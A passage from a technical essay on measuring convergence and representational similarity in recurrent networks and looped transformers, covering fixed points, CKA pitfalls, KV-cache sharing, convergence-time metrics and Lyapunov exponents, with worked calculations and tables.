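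Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for fixed points with the changing inputs set to zero. A representative network for the memory task had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered bits, and unstable ones in between. To describe this layout, they started the network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where its state went. The resulting tables of transition probabilities were much more alike across architectures than the geometry was.

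A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one network has its eight stable states at the corners of a cube, and another has them at the corners of a box with one side three times as long as the others. The variances along the three axes are 1, 1 and 1 in the cube and 9, 1 and 1 in the box, so linear CKA is

$$\frac{9 + 1 + 1}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{83}} = 0.70.$$

Both networks store the same three bits, and the output weights can undo the stretch. CKA between final states can therefore be high despite a difference that matters, as in the three systems, or lower because of one that has no effect on the task.

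The study is weaker evidence about final states than this calculation might suggest. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured geometry on the networks' responses to a series of test inputs, so their scores cover both settled states and the states leading up to them. In the sine-wave task, the state circles an unstable fixed point without settling there. They also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, which makes the layout of fixed points look somewhat more universal than it is. Even after this exclusion, the layout varied with the activation function on the third task.

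Networks with the same layout can also differ in mechanism. On the third task, the simplest recurrent networks accumulated the signal along a single direction in which the state hardly decays. Networks with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, accumulated it along many such directions. The fast, slow and spiral systems also share a layout, since each has one stable fixed point per input, but they differ in the matrix $A$, which describes how the state moves near that point.

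### Can the endpoint replace the path?

If a network's answer depends only on its final state, two networks with the same final states and output layers are interchangeable for anyone who needs only their answers, however they reached those states. Discarding what a looped model stored on its earlier passes, as Huang and colleagues did, is a good way to test whether its answer depends only on the final state.

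A transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has processed, and later tokens read them through attention. A looped transformer normally stores a separate set for each pass, so the third pass of a new token reads what earlier tokens stored on their third pass. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes 2,788 kilobytes per token in Huginn with 32 passes. Keeping only the last set takes 169 kilobytes. Every pass of a new token then reads the keys and values from the earlier tokens' last pass, and those from their previous passes are discarded.

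Huang and colleagues prove when this is harmless. The stored memory has to converge, and the new token's update has to bring any two states closer together by at least a constant factor $r < 1$, whichever pass's memory it reads. If the update also responds smoothly to changes in memory, the new token reaches the same fixed point whether it reads all the sets in turn or only the last. Errors from the early passes shrink on every later pass. After a finite number of passes $T$, the token's distance from its fixed point is at most

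$$r^T\,\|h_0 - h^*\| + \frac{1 - r^T}{1 - r}\,\beta\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the error in the stored memory and $\beta$ is how strongly the update responds to it. The first term is unfinished settling. The second works like the constant push in the table, and over many passes its factor approaches 2 for $r = 0.5$ and 20 for $r = 0.95$. How safely we can discard the path therefore depends on the contraction rate, which the final states don't reveal.

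*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) tested single-set memory on Huginn and Ouro. Huang and colleagues tested it on three of their own 1.6-billion-parameter models, trained with different numbers of passes. The table gives accuracy on school maths questions.

| Model | All sets | Last set only | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
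| Huginn, 16 passes | 30.9% | 32.5% | Schwethelm and colleagues |
| Ouro, 4 passes | 78.1% | 0.2% | Schwethelm and colleagues |
| Always trained with 5 passes | 50.6% | 21.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| Trained with a random number, 5 on average | 44.1% | 47.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| The same, with learned probabilities | 50.3% | 47.9% | Huang and colleagues |

Huginn's states converge and Ouro's keep drifting, so the first two rows fit the argument. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reports the same contrast.

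The result for Ouro is disputed, though. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Ouro's developers found that keeping only the last set barely lowered accuracy, while keeping only the first cut it from 78.9% to 18.7%. Schwethelm and colleagues suspect that the developers kept every set for the prompt and discarded sets only for generated tokens. An experiment by Lu and colleagues fits this explanation. They kept every set for the latest 16 or 64 tokens, which left most of each prompt with only its last set. Ouro then finished at most 2 of 24 answers, compared with 23 when it had all the sets.

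Even in Ouro, much of the path may be unnecessary. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave the first pass its own keys and values and let the other three passes share one set, accuracy recovered to 72.4%. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) also reports that Ouro's keys and values change less with each of its four passes. This is consistent with the drift that Blayney and colleagues saw over 128 passes, because steps can shrink without the state ever settling.

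Huginn and Ouro differ in many ways, so something other than convergence might explain the contrast. The comparison by Huang and colleagues is better controlled because their models share a design and training data. They also trained small models that always ran five passes, and varied only how many of those passes the training algorithm adjusted for. When it adjusted for all five, keeping only the last set raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 21%. When it adjusted for only the last two, the increase was at most 3%, and the models also stayed stable when run for 64 passes, but their predictions at five passes were somewhat worse. Huang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between their models could be due to chance.

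The endpoint also has to be the fixed point, but a model may stop far from it. A small model trained with five passes settled on 206 of 304 texts, but the earlier tokens typically needed about 150 passes to do so. Using memory from the settled states gave a new token almost exactly the same final state as the full process, with a relative difference of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with 0.27 when using memory from the fifth pass.

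For a model that converges, the remaining errors can be rare but large. Lu and colleagues replayed 4,541 token positions through Huginn with only the last set. The most likely next token changed at 35 positions, close to the 32 where it changed when they kept every set and only increased the numerical precision. But the predicted probabilities changed substantially at nine positions, while the increase in precision changed them substantially at only one. All nine positions were in four of the 48 prompts.

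### What is left of the defence?

For questions about function, the defence holds if both networks run until they settle, have the same output layers, and let nothing else read their intermediate states. The last condition fails in a looped transformer that keeps every set, because later tokens read the intermediate states of earlier ones, so the path helps determine the answer. The defence also fails if the networks stop early. At step 6, the fast, slow and spiral systems would give an output layer three very different states.

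Two networks with identical final states can still differ in how much computation they need to reach them. The slow system does 13 times as much work as the fast one to reach the same answer, and the number of steps depends on the contraction rate and the chosen tolerance. A fixed point can make a shortcut possible, but the shortcut has to be accurate. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the looped model's final state directly from the prompt, then ran the loop once on that prediction. Their largest model processed long prompts 1.79 times faster this way, but its accuracy on maths questions fell from 47.9% to 32.9%.

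That shortcut also shows why final states are poor evidence of mechanism. The small network runs each of its two blocks of layers once. If it predicted the final states perfectly, CKA between it and the looped model would be 1, even though only the looped model repeats a computation. Looped models that settle can also differ from each other. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In a retrofitted Llama, each pass through the loop repeated the pattern of the middle layers of an ordinary Llama. Huginn also settles, but its pattern didn't match that of any ordinary model they examined.

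If two networks have the same final state for every possible input, a small change to the input moves both final states equally, so we can measure robustness to input changes from the final states alone. The networks can still differ in how they recover when the state itself is disturbed, because recovery depends on the update rule around the fixed point. We can measure recovery by pushing the state and recording what follows, or calculate it from the derivatives of the rule.

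A calculation of how quickly disturbances shrink has to include the whole update rule. For the retrofitted Llama, Blayney and colleagues report a spectral radius of 0.48, which would mean that repeated steps eventually shrink a disturbance by at least about half each time. But this figure covers only the part of the update that carries the old state forward, and leaves out the attention and feed-forward layers. In Raven-Llama, another Llama converted into a looped model, Lu and colleagues found that the stored keys converged more slowly, with each pass reducing their distance from their last values to about 0.81 of what it had been.

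## What does timing a network's convergence reveal?

With each pass through Raven-Llama, the distance between the stored keys and their final values shrinks to about 0.81 of what it was. At that rate, the distance falls to about 1% of its starting size after 22 passes, because $0.81^{22} \approx 0.01$. This number is a convergence time, the first step after which the state stays within a chosen tolerance of its final value. Unlike a similarity score between final states, it can distinguish a network that settles in 7 steps from one that needs 90.

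### From a contraction rate to a number of steps

If each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $r$, then a fraction $r^t$ of the starting distance is left after $t$ steps. Setting $r^t$ equal to the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and taking logarithms gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/r)},$$

rounded up to a whole step. For a tolerance of 1%, the numerator is 4.61. The fast system from the previous section has $r = 0.5$ and needs $4.61/0.693 = 6.6$, so 7 steps. The slow system, with $r = 0.95$, needs $4.61/0.0513 = 89.8$, so 90. The spiral shrinks by 0.9 per step while it rotates, and needs $4.61/0.105 = 43.7$, so 44.

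A tolerance of 0.1% makes all three times about 1.5 times as long. When each network has a single contraction rate, the choice of tolerance changes the times but not the ratio between two networks' times. That ratio can change when parts of the state converge at different rates. Suppose that 98% of a network's starting distance halves at every step and the other 2% shrinks by only 1% per step. This network gets within 5% of its fixed point in 5 steps, while one with a single rate of 0.9 takes 29. At a tolerance of 1%, the first network is slower, taking 69 steps against 44. Convergence times are therefore worth reporting at several tolerances.

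The definition requires the state to *stay* within the tolerance because the distance can grow before it shrinks. For example, if two units are $a$ and $b$ away from their fixed points, and each step changes these distances to $0.5a + 2b$ and $0.5b$, the distance roughly halves at each step in the long run. But starting from $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the first step doubles it, and the state needs 13 steps to get within 1%. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) describes this kind of behaviour in looped transformers that normalise the input to each layer. Disturbances eventually shrink at every fixed point verified in the paper, even where a single step can enlarge them.

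### Which change should we time?

The formula uses the distance to the fixed point, which researchers usually don't know. They often time the change from one step to the next instead, but this can be misleading:

| | Fast | Slow | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until 1% of the distance remains | 7 | 90 | 44 |
| Steps until one step covers less than 1% of the starting distance | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Distance remaining at that point | 1.6% | 19% | 1.8% |

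As with CKA between consecutive steps, the slow system appears settled too early, passing this test before the spiral does and with a fifth of the distance left. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that can correct for this. If every step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most $\kappa < 1$ times what it was, the remaining distance is at most the latest step divided by $1 - \kappa$. A step of 0.01 therefore leaves at most 0.02 for $\kappa = 0.5$ and at most 0.2 for $\kappa = 0.95$. The bound doesn't cover the two-unit example, where one step can move two states further apart.

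*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) uses a stopping rule that is even more exposed to this problem. The rule measures how much each update differs from the one before, and stops the loop when this difference falls below a tolerance twice in a row. For a state converging at a single rate $r$, the difference is proportional to $(1-r)^2 r^t$. With a tolerance of 1% of the starting distance, the rule would stop the slow system on its third step, with about 86% of the distance left. It would also stop a state that moves in a straight line at constant speed and never converges. The paper tests tolerances from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ and judges them by prediction quality, which is a reasonable way to choose a stopping rule, but the resulting stopping times aren't necessarily convergence times.

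Measuring the distance to a late reference step avoids mistaking small steps for convergence. Blayney and colleagues used the 128th pass. With that reference, the slow system appears to need 88 steps, close to the actual 90. However, any trajectory gets close to its own last recorded step, even if it never settles. A state drifting at constant speed comes within 1% of its 128th state at step 127, and within 1% of its 256th state at step 254. Moving the reference later is an easy check, because the convergence time should barely change if the state has settled.

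Researchers can also time how long the model's output takes to settle. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes a rule proposed by Huginn's developers, which stops work on a token once the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For small differences it grows with the square of the difference, so it shrinks roughly as $r^{2t}$ when the state's distance shrinks as $r^t$. A tolerance of 0.0005 on the output is therefore much looser than the same tolerance on the state.

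The choice between state and output makes a large difference. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tracked both in eight models. They counted a token's state as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as large as its early ones, and its prediction as decided at the first pass after which the most likely next token never changed. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, a looped version of the language model OLMo, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the models' answers were decided at the first pass. Between 73% and 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the decision, and it mostly made the chosen token more likely. In Huginn, only 33% of the tokens were decided at the first pass, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes for 90% to be decided.

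The gap is clearest in the smaller Ouro model, where only 10% to 19% of states settled even though most predictions were fixed after one pass. The model therefore appears to converge quickly if we time its output, but hardly at all if we time its state.

Whether a network appears to converge can also depend on how change is measured. In the model from *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* that always trained with two passes, the measured change in the state's direction fell from 0.020 at the second pass to 0.003 at the sixth. The change in the whole state, relative to its length, levelled off at 12% to 20% because the state keeps growing, so the convergence time at a 2% tolerance would be infinite. The model's predictions got worse with extra passes even as the direction settled, so neither measurement could be used to choose the number of passes.

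### Timing each token in a looped model

Logan made one of the most detailed measurements of how long a looped language model takes to converge. The model is small, with 57 million parameters, two ordinary layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. Its state starts as random noise, and every pass receives the input again. Logan trained it on 12.9 billion tokens of educational web text and sampled the number of passes anew for each training step, with an average of about eight and a maximum of 32. Training included no penalty for long computation and no mechanism for stopping early.

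Logan then ran the trained model for 16 passes and compared each pass with the one before. A token counted as moving if the KL divergence between its two predictions exceeded 0.001.

| Pass | Mean output change (KL) | Mean state change | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 24.7 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 7.85 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 2.60 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 1.52 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
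| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.34 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.030 | 0.1% |

The median token settles at pass six, meaning that it makes its last large change on that pass. 73% of tokens are still moving on pass six, but about 40% make their last large change then, so the share still moving falls to 33% on pass seven. Published convergence times can easily differ by one step depending on whether the author counts the last large change or the first small one.

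We can also check the formula against these figures. From pass 4 to pass 8, the state change shrinks by a factor of about 0.58 per pass and the output change by about 0.36, which is close to the square of 0.58. From pass 8 to pass 16, the factors are about 0.65 and 0.60. Both changes therefore shrink more slowly, especially the output change, probably because the few slow tokens account for most of the average KL divergence at late passes. A single contraction rate describes the middle passes fairly well but not the last ones.

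To test whether these differences between tokens were useful, Logan stopped each token once its output change fell below a threshold, a rule that needs no training. Logan reports that this matched the quality of running every token for eight passes while using 4.94 passes on average, 38% fewer. Logan also trained a linear classifier to predict from a token's current state whether its most likely next token would still change. Stopping tokens with this classifier took 7.99 passes on average to reach the same quality.

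The saving is less impressive than it sounds, because running every token for five passes works almost as well. Prediction error was 3.189 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for eight uniform passes and 3.199 for five. In Logan's table, the stopping rule's error is 3.192 at an average of about five passes (4.94), within about 0.003 of the eight-pass result, and reaches 3.189 only at an average of seven. The rule has a larger advantage over the router, whose error at five passes was 3.268. But the router is a weak baseline, a linear classifier that uses only one state as input, and a better router might do as well as the stopping rule.

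On average, the model stopped after 3.58 passes for spaces, 3.81 for numerals, 4.16 for punctuation and 4.25 for words. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, numerals took the most passes. Logan suggests that those stories contain simple arithmetic, and that numerals on the web are often isolated and hard to predict however many passes the model makes.

The main results come from one model size and one training run, although the stopping rule also did better than the router on the smaller model. Logan didn't achieve an actual speed-up, because the test code ran every token to the maximum depth and discarded the unneeded work. Running five uniform passes was about 1.5 times as fast as running eight, which is roughly the best the stopping rule could achieve.

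Huang and colleagues measured convergence depth in the much larger Huginn. They divided each change in a token's state by the length of the previous state, and counted the token as converged at the first pass from which this ratio stayed below 2% until the end of the recording. Tokens later in a text often converged before earlier ones, and convergence depth had a correlation of only 0.14 with position in the text. A token can converge before the earlier tokens it reads from if it gives little attention to the ones that are still changing. However, the slow system started from zero would pass the 2% test at step 26 with 26% of its distance left, so some tokens counted as converged may still have further to move.

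Prairie and colleagues made similar measurements on four sizes of Parcae, using 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each. Over 15 passes, the three smaller models (140 to 770 million parameters) settled quickly, and the largest (1.3 billion) settled more slowly. Huginn settled over its usual 32 passes. In all these models, attention patterns stabilised along with the states.

They also trained new Parcae models from scratch at the same four sizes, with either a random number of passes or exactly eight. Only the models trained with a random number approached fixed points. At the largest size, the two kinds of model predicted text almost equally well, with perplexities of 12.33 and 12.32. Timing can therefore reveal a difference between models that perform almost equally well.

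### Reaction times for vision models

Psychologists use reaction times to study how people reach decisions. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, looked for an equivalent in recurrent networks. They trained the networks to approach a stable state and to report how uncertain they were about their answer at each step. Their metric is the area under the curve of uncertainty over time,

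$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt,$$

where $\epsilon(t)$ is the uncertainty at time $t$ and $T$ is the last step. No human reaction times went into the training.

Unlike convergence time, the area under the uncertainty curve doesn't depend on a tolerance. If uncertainty starts at 1 and is multiplied by $r$ at each step, the area approaches $1/(1-r)$, which is 2 for $r = 0.5$ and 20 for $r = 0.95$. But the same area can come from a slow decision or from a failure to decide. Over 40 steps, an uncertainty that stays at 0.25 gives an area of 10, and one that starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per step gives almost the same area. Goetschalckx and colleagues did find ambiguous images on which uncertainty stayed high to the end. Reporting the final uncertainty along with the area would distinguish the two cases.

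They tested the metric on four tasks:

| Task | Network accuracy | Correlation of the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | 0.31 with human times ("yes" images) |
| Which basket will a ball fall into after bouncing off planks? | 84% | 0.31 with human times |
| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | 99% | 0.84 with path length (connected mazes) |
| Is a scene natural or man-made? | 73% on the images shown to people | 0.19 with human times |

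The direct correlations with human times are modest. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation, and 0.19 for about 4%. The maze correlation is much higher, but it relates the network's times to path length rather than to human times. Earlier experiments found that people also take longer on longer paths.

The patterns within each task are more persuasive. On the dot task, the metric rose with the distance between the dots. It correlated more strongly with a distance that accounts for narrow passages and nearby edges (0.80) than with straight-line distance (0.45), and the same is true of people's reaction times. In recordings, the network's activity spread from the dots until it filled the object, which explains why distance matters.

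The number of T-junctions in a maze affects how long people take, but it had no detectable effect on the metric. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network can explore several branches at once. If they are right, the mismatch in timing reveals that people and the network solve the mazes differently.

### How the time grows with the problem

A single convergence time reveals little about the method a network uses, so Zhang and colleagues measure how the time grows with input length. For each position in the input, they record the pass at which the network's answer reaches its final value and stops changing. They then take the latest of these times over all positions, using only inputs the network solves correctly.

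If a network takes the same time to converge on short and long inputs, it has found a shortcut or is only refining an answer it already has. If the time grows with the logarithm of the input's length, this suggests that the network combines pieces in parallel, first in pairs, then in fours, and so on. Time that grows in proportion to the length suggests that the network works through the input in order.

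To check the method, Zhang and colleagues built a network that receives one new token per pass, so it has to work in order. The measured time grew by 1.00 pass per token. They then trained looped transformers on lists of shuffles of four or five objects, where the correct answer at each position is the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. Every network that learned the task worked through the list at a nearly constant speed, although a parallel method would have needed far fewer passes. In three comparisons of 16 training runs each, timing measurements like these predicted which networks would succeed on longer inputs, but similarity scores near the end of the loop did not.

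### Does the state settle, and does the start matter?

Convergence time also depends on where the state starts. With a fixed absolute tolerance, the slow system needs about 45 more steps if it starts ten times as far from its fixed point. In a network with several fixed points, a different start can lead to a different answer.

A network is path independent if its final state for a given input doesn't depend on where it starts. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, introduced a test for this called the Asymptotic Alignment score. The researcher runs each input twice, first from the usual starting state and then from the final state of a different input. The score is the average cosine between the two final states for the same input. A score near 1 suggests that the network is path independent.

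They then used an optimiser to search for starting states that would lead the network somewhere else:

| Task and network | Score | Accuracy | Score after the search | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

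The search found harmful starting states only for the networks that already had low scores, so the simple swap seems to be a good test in these cases. Across many networks, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on problems harder than those in training. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the score and accuracy, and penalising path independence lowered both, so the relationship is probably causal. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, path independence did not predict which training runs would succeed on longer inputs.

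The score is a cosine between final states, so it flattens near 1 like CKA. A score of 0.99 allows an angle of 8° between the two states. The score would also be 1 for a network that sends every input to the same state. With too few passes, a low score may only mean that the state still depends on its starting point. Anil and colleagues trained some networks that scored poorly after the number of passes used in training but well after many more.

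Path independence also doesn't guarantee that the state stops moving. One of their maze networks ended in repeating cycles, which differed between the two solvers they used. The network still scored 0.99 and solved more than 99.9% of the mazes. Because its state never settles, only the convergence of its answer can be timed.

Lyapunov exponents offer a more direct way to test whether a system converges. Make a tiny change $\delta_0$ to the state, follow the resulting difference $\delta_t$ over many steps, and compute

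$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|}.$$

For a system with a single contraction rate $r$, the exponent is $\lambda = \ln r$, so the convergence time is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(-\lambda)$. Small differences die out when $\lambda$ is negative and grow exponentially when it is positive. If the state stays within bounds while small differences grow, the system is chaotic and never settles. Because differences can grow in some directions and shrink in others, a full analysis gives one exponent for each dimension of the state.

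*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* computed these exponents for Huginn and the smaller Ouro model. Huginn converged in every dimension, while Ouro was mildly chaotic. The distinction matters for timing because a chaotic model won't converge however long it runs, and the paper notes that similarity between states can't distinguish chaos from slow convergence. The paper also measured the largest exponent at eight points in Huginn's training and found that convergence emerged early and persisted.

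These measurements average over a finite number of passes, and single passes can behave differently. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined 64 chains of text that Huginn had generated. In nine of them, at least one direction of the state expanded during the middle passes, by up to about 25% per pass. The state can still converge in the long run, since other passes can more than offset this expansion, but it's another reason not to extrapolate a convergence time from a rate measured over one or two passes.

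### Does slow mean difficult?

There is mixed evidence that convergence time measures how hard an input is. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) trained looped models on a synthetic task with a known number of operations per example, and harder examples took more passes. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, ranked the examples by difficulty almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. The change in the state had a correlation of only 0.69, and this varied a lot between training runs.

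On more realistic problems, the relationship mostly disappears. Olszowiec and colleagues compared five difficulty levels of competition maths problems. The share of tokens that settled differed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels in every model. The number of times the most likely token changed during the loop hardly differed either. The one exception they report is Huginn on simple arithmetic, where this number rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the operands grew from one digit to three. A hard maths problem may take a model more written steps without making any single token slow to settle.

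Training can affect convergence time as much as the input does. Logan's models stopped improving at the average number of passes they had trained with, four in one case and eight in the other. Zhang and colleagues found a more precise version of this pattern when they trained networks on the same shuffling task but allowed different numbers of passes for an input of $n$ tokens. Networks with $2n$ passes processed 0.51 tokens per pass, those with $n$ processed 1.00, and those with $n/4$ processed 4.00. A list of 32 shuffles would therefore take about 63 passes in one network and 8 in another, though the task is identical, because training did not require the slower network to finish sooner.

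A model's state can also keep moving without its predictions improving. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model for six passes instead of the four used in training, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined single passes of Huginn and Ouro that reduced the probability of the correct answer. Some moved the state in a helpful direction but too far. In four settings, taking only a quarter of the step turned 72% to 83% of such failures into improvements. A model that overshoots and comes back will take a long time to converge, though the extra passes may contribute nothing.

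### Comparing times between networks

One pass may take much more computation in some networks than in others. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, a pass runs 48 layers with a width of 2,048 units in the larger Ouro model, 4 layers with a width of 5,280 in Huginn, and 8 layers with a width of 1,536 in the largest Parcae model. The computation in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width. By that estimate, one Ouro pass takes about as much computation as 1.8 Huginn passes or 11 Parcae passes. Counting arithmetic operations until convergence is therefore usually a fairer way to compare networks than counting passes.

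Even within one network, what counts as one step is partly a matter of definition. If we count two passes of the slow system as one step, its contraction rate becomes $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ and its convergence time falls from 90 steps to 45, although the system has not changed.

Two networks can also take equally long to converge but follow different paths. A system that moves straight towards its fixed point at a rate of 0.9 needs 44 steps, as many as the spiral, but the spiral travels five times as far. A network can even converge quickly to the wrong fixed point. When Prairie and colleagues kept only the memory from the last pass, the two larger Parcae models still converged, but to different fixed points than before, and their predictions got worse.

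The growth of convergence time with input length is harder to match by accident, but it still has more than one possible explanation. A constant time could come from a shortcut or from mere refinement, and an answer may become readable well after the network has done the underlying computation. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict their claims about mechanism to networks that passed a further test. They replaced the state at one position on one pass, let the network continue, and checked that the disruption spread through later positions at the speed predicted from the convergence times.

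## How can whole trajectories be compared?

A convergence time reduces a whole trajectory to one number, so it cannot distinguish networks that take equally long but follow different paths. To compare the paths, we can apply CKA at every step or use dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules that determine how states change instead of the states themselves.

### CKA at every pair of steps

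We can record two networks on the same inputs, one for $S$ steps and the other for $T$, and compute CKA between every step of one and every step of the other. This gives an $S \times T$ grid of scores.

The fast and slow systems from earlier, with contraction rates $r$ of 0.5 and 0.95, illustrate such a grid. Here each system has a single unit, and both start from the same values $h_0$, which differ between inputs and are uncorrelated with the final values $h^*$. The state at step $t$ is $r^t h_0 + (1 - r^t)\,h^*$. When the two systems are compared at the same step, CKA is 1 at the start, 0.55 after one step and 0.08 after four. It then climbs to 0.31 at step 10, 0.90 at step 27 and 0.9999 at step 90, which is the only one of these values that a comparison of final states would give.

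Elsewhere in the grid, step 1 of the fast system scores almost 1 with steps 13 and 14 of the slow one, and step 2 scores almost 1 with step 27. These high scores form a ridge with a slope of about 13.5, which is the ratio of the two systems' convergence times before rounding. This shows that the systems pass through the same arrangements of inputs at different speeds.

This comparison works only because the inputs start in different states. When they all start in the same state, every score between these two systems is 1 after the start, so the grid has no ridge.

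### Similarity to the last step

Researchers often reduce the grid for a single network to one curve, the CKA between each step and the final step. This curve always ends at 1 because the last score compares a state with itself. If we stop the slow system at step 10, its curve rises from 0.69 at the start to 0.91 at step 5 and 0.996 at step 9, even though the state at step 10 still has 60% of the way to go to its fixed point.

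Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, used such a curve to compare two ways of training the looped model Ouro by reinforcement learning. In the standard method, GRPO, the reward for a correct answer acts directly only on the prediction from the last of the four passes. Their method, RLTT, spreads the reward over the predictions from all four. They worried that this might make the early states copies of the final one, leaving nothing for the later passes to compute.

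To check, they took 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, a maths competition, recorded the state at the last token of each problem, and computed CKA between each pass and the fourth. The table also includes their accuracy figures for MATH-500, a different set of maths problems, with the models limited to that many passes.

| Passes | CKA with pass 4, RLTT | CKA with pass 4, GRPO | Accuracy, RLTT | Accuracy, GRPO |
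|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.849 | 0.836 | 37.4% | 32.4% |
| 2 | 0.869 | 0.788 | 81.2% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.974 | 84.8% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 86.0% | 71.6% |

Williams and Tureci conclude that RLTT doesn't cause an early collapse, and the nearly equal scores at the first pass support this. They interpret the rise in similarity at every pass under RLTT as steady refinement, and the dip at the second pass under GRPO as drift followed by late correction.

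I don't think the scores can support a strong conclusion. Under RLTT, the score rises by only 0.02 from the first pass to the second, and there are no error bars. Thirty inputs are also very few for a wide layer. If the representations have an effective rank of 20, out of a possible 29, even unrelated ones would score 0.69 on average.

A steady rise in CKA with the fourth pass isn't evidence of settling either. If a single unit's activations turned by 10° on every pass, the first three passes would have CKAs of 0.75, 0.88 and 0.97 with the fourth. Ouro's state keeps drifting in longer runs, so it hasn't settled by the fourth pass, where the computation stops.

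The accuracy columns suggest that similarity to the last pass is a poor guide to how useful a pass is. Between the first and second pass, accuracy doubles under GRPO while similarity to the last pass falls, and it more than doubles under RLTT while similarity barely changes. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from different problems and cover whole written answers.

### A model that writes first and copies later

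Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, combined CKA with direct measurements of how much each pass changes the state. Their looped model has a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes anew for every token and unit on every pass. If $o_t$ is the new state that the shared layers propose and $g_t$ is the gate, the update is

$$h_t = g_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot o_t,$$

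where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate of 1 copies the old state, and a gate of 0 replaces it with the proposal.

In their largest model of this kind, which makes six passes, they describe an early phase that writes more and a later phase that mostly copies. The length of the proposal stays between 93 and 99, but the change that enters the state shrinks from 17.6 on the first pass to 6.5 on the sixth, or from 18% to 7% of the proposed change. The early phase is "write-heavy" only relative to the later one, since its average gate is about 0.82 and most of the old state survives.

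About four fifths of the improvement also comes in the first two passes. Prediction error falls from 5.29 nats before the first pass to 3.77 after it, 3.14 after the second, and 2.68 at the end.

Hegazy and colleagues report higher CKA between states on different passes than between the layers of an ordinary transformer of the same depth. They suggest that the shared layers have learned one broadly useful transformation instead of a specialised one for each depth. But the gate alone could produce high scores, because if each pass changes the state only slightly, successive states will score near 1 whatever transformation the layers compute. The measurements of the gate and the update are better evidence for the two phases than CKA, because they directly record how much each pass wrote to the state.

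They also say that the representation has converged by the sixth pass. Two of their results make me doubt this. Running the model for 8, 10 and 12 passes raised the prediction error to 2.69, 2.72 and 2.74, whereas at a fixed point it would have stayed the same. When they saved memory by storing the keys and values from only one pass, using those from the last pass gave worse accuracy than using those from the first. Huang and colleagues showed that keeping only the last set is harmless when a model converges, so this result also suggests that the state was still changing.

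### Stacking every step into one matrix

To get a single score instead of a grid, we can stack the states from all $T$ steps into one tall matrix, with a row for each combination of input and step, and compute CKA once. However, this counts each step equally, and a long recording consists mostly of settled states.

Suppose that two networks have completely unrelated states for the first $m$ steps and identical states afterwards. If the units are uncorrelated, with the same variance throughout, and there are many more rows than units, only the settled rows contribute to the numerator of CKA, while all rows contribute to the denominator. The score is

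$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \left(1 - \frac{m}{T}\right)^2.$$

If two trajectories are unrelated for 10 steps, their CKA is 0.25 for a recording of 20 steps, 0.81 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000, so we can get almost any score by choosing when to stop recording.

The same thing happens with the fast and slow systems. The last column of this table shows the scores after we subtract each input's fixed point from its states, which leaves only the approach to the fixed point.

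| Steps recorded | Stacked CKA | Stacked CKA without the fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

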